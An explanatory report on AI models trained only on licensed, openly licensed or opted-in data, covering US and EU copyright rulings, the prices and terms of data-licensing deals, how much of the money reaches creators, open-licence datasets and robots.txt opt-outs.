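# AI models trained on licensed or consented data: cost, market value and ethical weight

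## What it means to train a model only on permitted data

A licensed-only model is a generative AI model (one that produces text, pictures, sound or video) trained only on material that its developer owns, has licensed by contract, or may use under an open licence or as public domain. Most of the best-known models do not qualify, because their developers gathered much of their training data by scraping, or using automated programs to copy material from the web, and rely on exceptions in copyright law instead of permission. A smaller group of companies asks or pays first, and presents this to customers as a reason to buy from them and trust them.

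Training starts from a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To build a language model, the developer runs text through the function, has it predict each next word, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds on enough text, the model can continue almost any passage. Developers usually train image generators by adding random noise to captioned pictures and training the model to remove it.

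Either way, training usually requires the developer to copy works into a data set, format them and process them, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship. Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying, and it applies automatically when someone writes or draws something, so most recent material on the web belongs to somebody. Developers also need a lot of material, because models tend to improve with the amount and variety of their training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, on some 300 billion words from Wikipedia and other websites, according to Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. A developer can't ask each author individually at that scale, so it has to deal with a few large owners, use only works that are already free to use, or find a legal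 rule that makes asking unnecessary.

### Four ways to source the data

Bria, an Israeli company that makes image generators, is an example of contract licensing. It says it trains only on pictures licensed from sources such as the stock photography company Getty Images. Developers sign such contracts with whoever legally controls the work, often a publisher, a record label or a stock library. A photographer who uploaded pictures to a library years ago accepted its terms, which may or may not have covered AI training. Similarly, the people who made the material a developer owns outright sold or assigned their rights at some point, possibly with no thought of AI.

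Developers can use openly licensed and public domain material without negotiating. An open licence, such as some of the Creative Commons licences, lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Public domain works are no longer under copyright or never were. Comma v0.1, a language model released in 2025 by the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators, was trained only on these kinds of text. Creators of openly licensed works agreed to reuse by anyone, though often before generative models existed. An out-of-copyright novel has no rights holder who could give consent.

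A third group of developers scrapes the web but leaves out sites that have refused. Sites usually refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. The Swiss universities behind the language model Apertus, also from 2025, removed data from sites whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers, and they applied these refusals retroactively to pages that others had already collected. This is an opt-out arrangement, which allows use unless someone refuses, whereas opt-in requires permission first. The owner of a site with no posted refusal may be content with training or may never have heard of robots.txt. The site may also host work by people who have no control over the file.

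Finally, a developer may scrape data without asking permission, relying on a copyright exception, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, defended this practice to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, calling AI development an "acceptable, transformative and socially beneficial use of existing content".

Only contracts and open licences can therefore involve a creator's actual agreement, and even there it is often missing or very general. Evidence that a language model performs almost as well without opted-out websites does not show that a developer could manage on contracts alone, and the legality of scraping in one country is not evidence that creators accept it. A claim about one model also does not extend to the company that made it. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and computer scientist who used to work at Stability AI, told Scientific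 American that a company's audio developers might seek licences while colleagues building its text model do not.

### Consent, compensation and credit

Public argument about training data tends to conflate the complaints that developers didn't ask permission, didn't pay, and didn't credit their sources. Each complaint has a different remedy, and a developer can provide one without the others.

A recent European case, not about AI, shows that consent and payment can be separated. Under a Belgian law of 2022, authors and performers who have signed their exclusive rights over to a producer no longer decide who uses the work, but they keep a right to be paid by streaming and content-sharing services. They cannot waive or transfer that right. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser who proposes rulings to the EU's highest court), found this separation acceptable in principle,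 although he objected to some of the detailed rules. He added that rights holders must remain free to authorise use without payment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

Credit is the weakest of the three in practice. Many open licences require only that the user name the author, which is easy for someone reprinting a photograph. But a generative model's output normally does not show which works shaped it, and a developer can publish a long list of sources without asking or paying anyone on it.

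| Source of the data | Creator's consent | Compensation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or ownership | Only if the creator holds the rights, or agreed to terms that cover training | Usually, to the rights holder first | Depends on the contract |
| Open licence or public domain | General and in advance; none for public domain works | None | Many open licences require it |
| Scraped, opt-outs respected | Silence counts as permission | None | None required |
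| Scraped under an exception | None | None | None required |

The licensing movement's own language can blur the difference between creators and rights holders. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies licensed models, says that companies that get the consent of "training data providers" treat "creators" more fairly. That follows if the provider is the creator, but if the provider is a stock library or a record label, it depends on what the company passes on. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, similarly warns that a hasty decision by the EU's highest court could push Europe towards a licensing economy without settling questions of creator consent and revenue distribution.

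### Fair use in the United States

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges apply it case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the material. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for a lobby group of rights holders in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counted more than 100 copyright cases that rights holders had filed against AI companies by June 2026, most of them centered on fair use.

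The ruling with most bearing on permitted data is Bartz v. Anthropic, decided in June 2025. A group of authors had sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to IP Update, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, and had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan merely replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not.

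Alsup went further, calling piracy of books that anyone could buy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company trained on the copies at once and then threw them away (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025). But he did not need that rule to decide the case, since Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again. According to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026), Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026.

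Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a book, scans it and trains on it has acted lawfully. The author has earned at most the royalty on one sale and has not agreed to anything about AI. A company that advertises its training data as lawfully acquired has therefore not shown that the people who created it consented to its use.

The decision came from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. Two days later, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for an AI developer in Kadrey v. Meta, but largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought better-prepared plaintiffs might often win by showing that a model floods the market with competing works.

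On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence's use of material derived from Westlaw's headnotes to build a legal search tool was not fair use. Headnotes are the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write for each judgment. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross, a start-up, aspired to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a highly similar purpose.

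It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches. Ross's tool was non-generative, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* noted before the decision. It helped users find the law and did not write new text. A general chatbot trained on novels differs greatly from a rival search engine trained on a search engine's own notes. A music generator trained on recordings and sold to people who would otherwise license recordings looks closer to Ross. In late 2026, a US developer that trains without permission has some good precedents but no settled right to do so. A licence buys protection from that uncertainty, among other risks.

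### The European exception and its opt-out

An exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception covers works the user can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the use. Legislators wrote it before generative AI became a mass product, and lawyers have since disputed whether training a large model counts as mining.

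Advocate General Szpunar addressed the dispute on November 3, 2026, in the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, says that Google used its articles both to train its Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Szpunar advised the court to reject the questions on training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. He added that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He nonetheless said that, as a general rule, the mining exception allows training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

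According to Cornelißen's summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), that view has two conditions. The developer must have lawful access, which rules out using pirate sites or circumventing technical barriers. The developer must also respect opt-outs, which have to be machine-readable for online content. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and even a reservation in a website's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

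The opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) cautions that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes only provisional. Much of the press coverage concerned a different part of the case. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) dealt with Gemini's use of articles it fetches live to compose an answer, which Szpunar thinks may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A chatbot built on a fully licensed model could face the same problem, because the licences cover the training data and not what the system retrieves afterwards.

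If the court follows him, European law will take a middle position between requiring developers to ask first and letting them use data freely: they may use it unless the owner opts out. The economist Biga (2026) defends that position on grounds of cost in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for. He argues that a duty to license every item would create so many possible vetoes that much of the data would go unused. He estimates that an opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of potential extra EU output by 2035 compared with opt-in, out of the €1.2 trillion that an unrestricted exception could bring. These figures depend heavily on his assumption that opt-in would substantially slow AI development, which is much less certain than his point about transaction costs. He also acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for data owners.

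### How permission became a selling point

In January 2023 a group of artists and Getty Images began separate lawsuits over Stable Diffusion. Two months later Adobe launched its own image generator, Firefly. Adobe said Firefly was safe for commercial use because it was trained on Adobe's stock library and on openly licensed and public domain pictures. This was mainly a promise about legal risk to customers such as designers and advertising agencies, who had to worry about what they could lawfully publish.

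The ethical version of the pitch comes more from Newton-Rex. He resigned from Stability AI in November 2023 because the company trained on copyrighted work without asking the artists. His own team's music generator had used licensed recordings, but he objected to the company's position on fair use. He told Scientific American that every developer needs computing chips, skilled staff and training data. Companies spend millions on chips and staff, he said, and he could not see how to justify taking the data for free. After he left, journalists kept asking him which companies did things differently, so he founded Fairly Trained to give them an answer. The organisation was founded on the belief, both commercial and moral, that many consumers and companies would prefer to deal with developers who train with creators' consent.

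A buyer who accepts all this accepts several separate claims. The developer must have permission specifically for training, from someone entitled to give it. Outsiders must be able to verify that permission, which requires a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and on what terms. The model must also be good enough to use, although OpenAI, Meta and others have argued in court that AI needs unlicensed content to work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). There must be demand for it, and people may approve of licensed training but still choose a cheaper or better product. Neither a court's view of fair use nor sales figures can settle whether asking permission carries moral weight. The furthest inference is that a company that asks before it copies will also do better at alignment, the degree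 to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers, its users and the people it affects intend or would accept.

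## Buying permission through contracts

Developers and rights holders usually keep their contracts private, so outsiders piece prices together from press reports and company filings. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) found 73 publicly known data deals, 57 of them with no published price. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) compiled a table of 24 major transactions from 2020 to 2025, which supplies most of the prices below. Neither group is neutral, since Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, which builds tools for people to pool and sell their own data, and Jia and colleagues are proposing a data marketplace of their own design.

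| Material | Seller, buyer and date | Reported price | Do creators share in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp to OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | No |
| News | New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Magazines | Dotdash Meredith to OpenAI, May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | No |
| Forum posts | Reddit to Google, February 2024 | About $60 million a year | No |
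| Books | HarperCollins to an unnamed developer, November 2024 | $5,000 per title | Yes, half |
| Pictures | Shutterstock to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple, 2021–2024 | $25–30 million per deal | Partly |
| Pictures | Freepik to unnamed developers, 2024 | About $6 million for 200 million images | No |
| Music | SourceAudio to ElevenLabs and Music.AI, July 2025 | $10 million over several years | Yes |
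| Video | Individual creators to OpenAI and Meta, January 2025 | $1–4 a minute | Yes, directly |

Some of these fees cover more than training. Amazon can also use New York Times articles in summaries for its Alexa assistant, and Google gets an ongoing feed of Reddit posts that it can use in search. Nobody has published how these fees are split between training and other uses, so the news and forum prices are best read as upper limits on what the developers paid for training.

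### Publishers

A news publisher typically signs with one developer at a time and gives it access to an archive for a fixed period at a fixed fee. The Associated Press signed for two years and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, for five. As far as Jia and colleagues could tell from public information, such fees don't rise if the developer retrains on the material or earns more from it. News Corp took part of its payment in OpenAI credits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think such credits make it harder for a publisher to leave, because the publisher builds its systems around the developer's products.

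Newspapers usually own what their staff write, so they can sign deals with AI companies without asking the journalists. Le Monde is unusual in passing on 25% of its revenue from deals with OpenAI and Perplexity to its journalists, who had a union to bargain for them.

Book authors are in a stronger position, at least outside academic publishing. A standard trade contract gives the publisher the right to publish the book in certain forms and leaves all other rights with the author, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The Guild, which represents writers, concludes that a publisher has to ask before it licenses a book for training. HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors to ask permission to include their older non-fiction titles in a three-year licence, for a buyer that Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. Publishers Weekly (2024) confirmed the broad terms: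 $2,500 to each author who opted in and $2,500 to HarperCollins. The money is separate from any advance the author still has to earn back.

The buyer also agreed that its model would not output more than 200 consecutive words of a book, or more than 5% of the book's text, and promised not to scrape pirate sites. The Authors Guild approved of the limits and the individual requests, but not the even split. It believes that the right belongs to the author, and that a publisher acting as a go-between should keep something like an agent's commission plus its costs.

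Academic authors have often had no such choice. Educational and scholarly contracts tend to assign the whole copyright to the publisher, which can then license it. Taylor & Francis made roughly $10 million from a deal with Microsoft, and Wiley reported $23 million from AI licensing. The Bookseller, a trade magazine, noted concern that writers at these two publishers and at Oxford University Press could not opt out, whereas Cambridge University Press sought permission from 20,000 of its authors. A model trained on Cambridge's books and one trained on Wiley's could both be labelled "licensed", although only Cambridge asked its authors.

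### Stock libraries and platforms

Adobe held that its existing agreement with Adobe Stock contributors already allowed it to train Firefly on their pictures. It did not ask them again or let them opt out. In September 2023 it began paying an annual bonus based on how many of a contributor's approved images it had used and how often customers had licensed them in the preceding year. Adobe set the amount itself and did not publish a rate. When it later needed video, it commissioned new material, offering around $3 a minute for clips of people doing everyday things, according to press reports from April 2024.

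In late 2022, Shutterstock set up a fund that gives contributors part of its revenue from training deals, in proportion to how much of their work is in the data. Contributors can also keep their work out of future data sets. This arrangement is better than Adobe's on consent, but an opt-out offered after the first deals doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. Payments per image are also likely to be small. Freepik's price is two to four cents an image, before any split with contributors.

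Social platforms have gone furthest in selling material without involving the people who wrote it. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing. They gave permission only by clicking to accept terms that grant the company broad rights to reuse their posts. Some platforms have since changed their terms, though the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that doing so quietly could count as deceptive. Jia and colleagues list Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the companies that changed theirs.

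How much money reaches creators across the market is hard to establish. Jia and colleagues write that royalties "round to almost zero" against $677.3 million in disclosed deal value. But only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with creators, and only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500, the same as a single HarperCollins author's share. The near-zero total therefore mostly reflects missing information. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven deals out of 24 that pay the original creators and describe the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries. But their table marks some of those 17 as unclear, and it includes Meta's purchase of a stake in the data company Scale AI, which isn't a content licence. Both papers are good evidence that creators are often left out, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

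### Collective licences

Under a collective licence, an organisation signs on behalf of many rights holders and offers developers one set of terms. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024), from a blog run by an association of scholarly publishers, describes the purpose as reducing the cost of dealing with many owners who each have different terms. Music has worked this way for a century, with radio stations paying a collecting society instead of contacting each songwriter.

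The US-based Copyright Clearance Center, which earns its income from licensing, presents its AI licences as opt-in. The rights holder makes that choice, and for a journal article the rights holder is usually the publisher. In music, songwriters are more likely to belong personally to the society that licenses their work. GEMA, the German society for composers and lyricists, proposed a licence in September 2024 under which developers of music generators would pay 30% of their net income. Its Swedish counterpart, STIM, followed a year later with a licence that combines fees and a share of revenue, for songwriters who opt in.

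Some countries also allow extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society's licence covers rights holders who never joined the society, unless they object. Nordic countries have used it for decades in areas such as broadcasting. It solves the problem of unknown or unreachable owners, but it replaces their agreement with a right to opt out.

### Record labels

A recording of a song normally involves two copyrights. A label usually controls the recording, and a songwriter or music publisher controls the composition. A developer that wants to train on the recording has to license both.

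Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the next month. The settlements came with licences for new services, planned for 2026, that would use models trained on authorised music. The companies did not disclose what the start-ups paid, how long the licences last or how the money would be divided.

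Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether their names, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. This choice covers what the service produces. It is less clear that an artist could keep a label-controlled recording out of training, so a label may license recordings whose performers would have refused.

The lawsuits also make it harder to infer prices from the deals. A start-up that faces damages for past copying will pay something to end the case, and outsiders can't separate that payment from the fee for future training. Jia and colleagues flag four deals in their list as linked to litigation for much the same reason. In music, sales by smaller sellers are clearer evidence of price. SourceAudio licensed a catalogue of pre-cleared songs for $10 million, and independent labels working with the streaming service Audius sold tracks to European developers in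 2024 for between €0.30 and €2 each.

### People who sell their own data

The simplest way to get a creator's consent would be to buy from the creator. Almost no working market exists for personal data, such as years of social media posts, but there is some evidence on whether people would take part in one.

In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) ran two survey experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The European Research Council funded the work. In the first experiment, the researchers asked a control group to donate their X archive for free. They told other groups that they could sell it, either to a single researcher or on a marketplace with many buyers. Participants willing to sell named the lowest price they would accept, and were told that the sale would go through only if a randomly drawn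 offer was at least that high, so anyone who exaggerated their price risked losing a sale they would have been happy with.

About two thirds of participants in the first experiment agreed to sell. Offering money instead of asking for a donation raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points, and willingness was 6.8 points higher in the marketplace than with a single buyer. Around 64% of marketplace participants named a price within the suggested range, which went up to $1.75, whereas earlier studies had paid $5 to $10. In the second experiment, which compared university researchers with small and medium-sized companies as buyers, 62% agreed to sell. People were 5.5 points more willing to sell to researchers, but this difference could have been due to chance.

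These prices look lower than they are because the marketplace sale required at least 25 buyers, so a person asking for 50 cents could expect at least $12.50 in total. That may also explain why people preferred the marketplace. The suggested price range probably also pulled answers towards it. Most importantly, no data changed hands, and none of the buyers was a large AI developer. Among those who declined, the most common worry was who would use the data, and learning that it was a company training a commercial model might not have reassured them.

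Individuals already sell training material. Video creators sell footage they never published, and Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with specialists such as doctors and lawyers, pays experts by the hour to write training examples. Its annualized revenue was about $450 million in 2025. Contracts for commissioned work involve the most specific consent in this market, because the creator knows what the work is for before producing it. They can't cover what people have already written, which is most of what language models learn from.

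### What Bartz implies per token

The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, over books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries, comes with an exact count of works, so one can turn it into a price. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number at 482,460:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 works = $3,109 per work

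Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, take 70,000 words as the length of a typical novel, which is about 93,300 tokens:

$3,109 ÷ 93,300 tokens = 3.3 cents per token

At this rate, a trillion tokens, the equivalent of 10.7 million books, would cost about $33 billion. Developers of large models use more than a trillion tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate the practical supply of public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $500 billion.

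Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch. They assumed the writers would type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On these assumptions, a novel would cost $150 to write.

| Basis of the price | Per book | Per token | Per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $5,000 | 5.4 cents | $54 billion |
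| Bartz settlement, works covered | $3,109 | 3.3 cents | $33 billion |
| Bartz settlement, spread over all seven million pirated works | $214 | 0.23 cents | $2.3 billion |
| Typing at minimum wage | $150 | 0.16 cents | $1.6 billion |

If the average book were 100,000 words long, the first three figures per token would fall by 30%. The typing figure would stay the same, because a longer book takes proportionally longer to type. Book length affects the figure per token much less than the choice of row does.

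The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence because the parties were bargaining over legal damages, not the usefulness of text. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for most infringements, and the judge assessed the $3,000 figure by noting that it was four times the usual minimum. Both sides also settled to avoid risk, since the authors might have lost at trial and Anthropic might have faced a far larger verdict.

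The count of works also depends on legal eligibility. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines, because registration allows an owner to claim those damages. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* reports that the pirate libraries held seven million works, of which fewer than 500,000 qualified. Anthropic paid nothing for the rest, and their owners keep whatever claims they have. Dividing the settlement by all seven million works would lower the price per work by more than 90%.

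The settlement did not give Anthropic what a licensee would get. The class gave up claims about copying up to August 25, 2025, but kept all claims about later conduct and about anything the models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Some authors asked the judge to add a licensing scheme, but she declined because it went beyond the settlement.

It isn't clear that the money relates to training. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying for books it had used to train Claude, but the order records Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The court had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the remaining dispute was over how Anthropic had acquired and kept them. Buying each book second-hand for $10 would have avoided this liability for a tiny fraction of the sum.

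The HarperCollins deal is a better comparison because the publisher sold permission to a willing buyer. But it sold selected titles, with restrictions on output, to a developer that may have wanted good non-fiction in particular. Forum posts would not sell for $5,000 per 70,000 words. The top two rows therefore give some idea of what a careful buyer might pay for a few thousand good books, but they are of very little use for estimating the cost of a whole training set.

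The settlement shows how money moves from rights holders to authors. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that $3,127 would be left for each claimed work after the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. This is slightly more than the gross figure per work because nobody had claimed about 9% of the books. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book split the money evenly, which leaves the author about $1,560. Textbook authors may get far less. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) reports that many educational publishers argue for applying the ordinary royalty rate where a contract doesn't cover such payments, so an author on 10% would receive about $310. Some publishers had also claimed the whole amount by mistake and were correcting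 their claims. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the week of November 23, 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, of about 70% of each award.

### Who can afford to ask

Opponents of compulsory licensing argue that it would entrench the richest developers and still miss most creators. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the US Copyright Office that a consent requirement would "chill AI innovation" and that developers could not obtain consent at the necessary scale, even for works whose owners are known. In a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Biga adds to his point about vetoes. He argues that developers can move to countries with looser rules, and that charging a young industry too early might leave creators with no profitable companies to collect from.

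All three companies would save money if they did not have to pay, but Kandpal and Raffel, who think creators ought to be paid, have a similar worry. They estimated the cost of paying people the minimum wage to write ten developers' training data from scratch, then compared it with each developer's annual revenue. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of the developers and more than the entire revenue of three. They conclude that if the law required even these low payments, only the wealthiest companies could still train leading models. A licence to copy existing text could cost much less than the labour of writing it anew, because the owner can sell it again to the next developer.

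The main reply comes from the Copyright Alliance, the lobby group for rights holders that Kupferschmid leads. Its members sell licences and would gain from a rule that makes developers buy them. Its *AI Licensing* (2025) keeps a running list of agreements as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". Its *AI Copyright Licensing* cites music streaming, where owners and platforms eventually agreed on terms for a technology that had seemed to threaten copyright.

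The deals refute the strongest version of the objection, that licensing can't work. Developers are paying large sums, sometimes for uses that a US court might have allowed for free. The deals are much weaker evidence that the market reaches small rights holders, because the sellers are overwhelmingly companies that already hold large collections. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of Jia and colleagues' 73 deals, and OpenAI, Google and Perplexity together account for about 45% of them.

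This pattern may well last, because a buyer can't judge a data set without looking at it, and a buyer who has looked can copy it. Buyers also can't tell from a file whether the seller has the right to sell it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that both problems push trade towards intermediaries with a reputation to protect, and that individual creators have too little material to interest a large developer. Streaming is an imperfect precedent, because a streaming service can record each play of a song and pay for it, while a developer usually can't tell which of a trillion tokens contributed to an answer.

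The objection is also stronger for some media than for others. Freepik's 200 million pictures cost about as much as 1,900 books at the Bartz rate, which a start-up with ordinary venture funding could afford. SourceAudio's catalogue cost $10 million. In images and music, a few libraries and labels control enough material to train a useful model, so a small developer can license from them, as Bria and others have done. Web text has no equivalent seller. It has hundreds of millions of authors, most of whom have never registered a work or joined a collecting society, and finding one of them would usually cost more than their writing is worth.

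A licence priced as a share of revenue, like GEMA's, would spare small developers a large upfront payment but would not help them find the copyright owners. Developers of general-purpose language models can currently get news archives, books and expert writing through contracts, but a developer that wants permission for all its text has to get most of it some other way.

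## Permission through open licences and opt-outs

For the text it can't license by contract, a developer can rely on open licences or on opt-outs, neither of which involves contacting anybody.

### What an open licence permits

An open licence gives permission in advance to anyone who keeps to its terms. Definitions of "open" vary. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which presents the eight terabytes of text used to train the Comma models, follows the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, under which a work is open only if anyone may access, use, modify and share it for any purpose.

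| Licence or status | Condition on the user | In the Common Pile? |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain, or CC0 (a waiver of rights) | None | Yes |
| CC BY | Name the author | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | Name the author and share adaptations on the same terms | Yes |
| MIT and similar software licences | Keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| Creative Commons "non-commercial" | No commercial use | No |
| Creative Commons "no derivatives" | No sharing of altered versions | No |

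KL3M, another open collection, has a stricter licensing standard that also excludes CC BY-SA text. This rules out Wikipedia and leaves little except government documents.

Kandpal and colleagues concede that a rights holder who chose an open licence may never have considered language models, but they point out that most open licences grant rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". This is a good answer to the legal question of what the licence covers, but it doesn't show what the rights holder would have said if asked. The Common Pile includes public chat logs from Ubuntu users going back to 2004, when people asking for technical help could not have pictured a commercial chatbot.

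Writers often don't choose the licence their work is under. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, puts every post under CC BY-SA. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a comment takes on the licence of the project it is about. Writers accept these rules by taking part, much as Reddit users accept Reddit's terms, but an open licence gives permission to everyone rather than to one company that can sell it.

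Permission given through an open licence is also hard to take back. An author can stop offering a work under a Creative Commons licence, but people who already have a copy keep the rights it gave them. In July 2024 Stack Exchange stopped posting complete copies of its sites to the Internet Archive, a digital library, and began requiring a login to download them. Kandpal and colleagues instead used copies that community members had uploaded in December, which the licence allowed without the company's approval.

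Creative Commons has doubts about how well its own licences fit the present. Its *how to keep the internet human* (2026) describes a commons as a mutual commitment between people who make things and people who reuse them, and warns that without shared rules "we are losing the instinct to share". Creative Commons thinks AI has worsened a problem that already existed.

### Licences that nobody had the right to grant

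Licence laundering is reposting a work under a licence that the poster had no right to grant. Such a licence doesn't give anyone permission to use the work. For example, someone might upload someone else's television documentary to YouTube and label it CC BY, and the label would look the same as on a film the uploader had made.

Kandpal and colleagues responded by using only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers, and YouTube-Commons, a ready-made set of video transcripts. They replaced YouTube-Commons with more than 2,000 YouTube channels that they picked by hand. They also removed wikis that contained mostly song lyrics or transcripts.

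Licences were harder to verify on ordinary web pages. Software searched years of archived pages for a Creative Commons marker, but a marker may cover a photograph on the page and not the text. The researchers therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and only 537 passed. Some website owners also publish contradictory statements such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", which no program can interpret reliably.

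The licence on a collection does not necessarily cover its contents. Several large sets of scraped text, including Dolma and FineWeb, carry the ODC-By licence, which covers the database but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. A company that trains on FineWeb can truthfully say that it used an openly licensed data set, even though most of the people who wrote the pages gave no licence.

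In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) also excluded such collections. They started from the German part of an earlier open data set, and their stricter rules on licensing and quality cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. But they trusted the stated licences without auditing them, and relied on getting most material from institutions such as national libraries. About 14.5 billion tokens, or 9% of their finished collection, come from YouTube-Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had rejected. Both teams used the same definition of an open licence, so one can learn little from the phrase "openly licensed" without knowing how carefully a data set's makers checked the licences. Kandpal and colleagues accept that they may also have missed some laundered text.

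### How a website refuses

Most of the web carries no open licence, and under the EU's mining exception a lot then depends on how rights holders opt out. The oldest method is an entry in robots.txt, such as this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A site owner can tell GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to stay off the whole site by putting "Disallow: /" under its name in the site's robots.txt file. The format dates from 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to stop programs from overloading their servers. It lets owners specify which crawlers may fetch a page, but not what they may do with it afterwards. Owners also need to know each crawler's name, and Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, counted 63 AI-related crawlers. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found that 4.5% of websites had blocked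 crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but had not blocked its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, doesn't require site owners to list crawlers by name. The owner reserves all text and data mining through a small file on the site, a tag in the page, or a header that the server sends with the page. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, notes that its designers wrote it before generative AI appeared, to match the full scope of the EU exception. It therefore has no category for AI training, and an owner can't use it to object only to chatbots.

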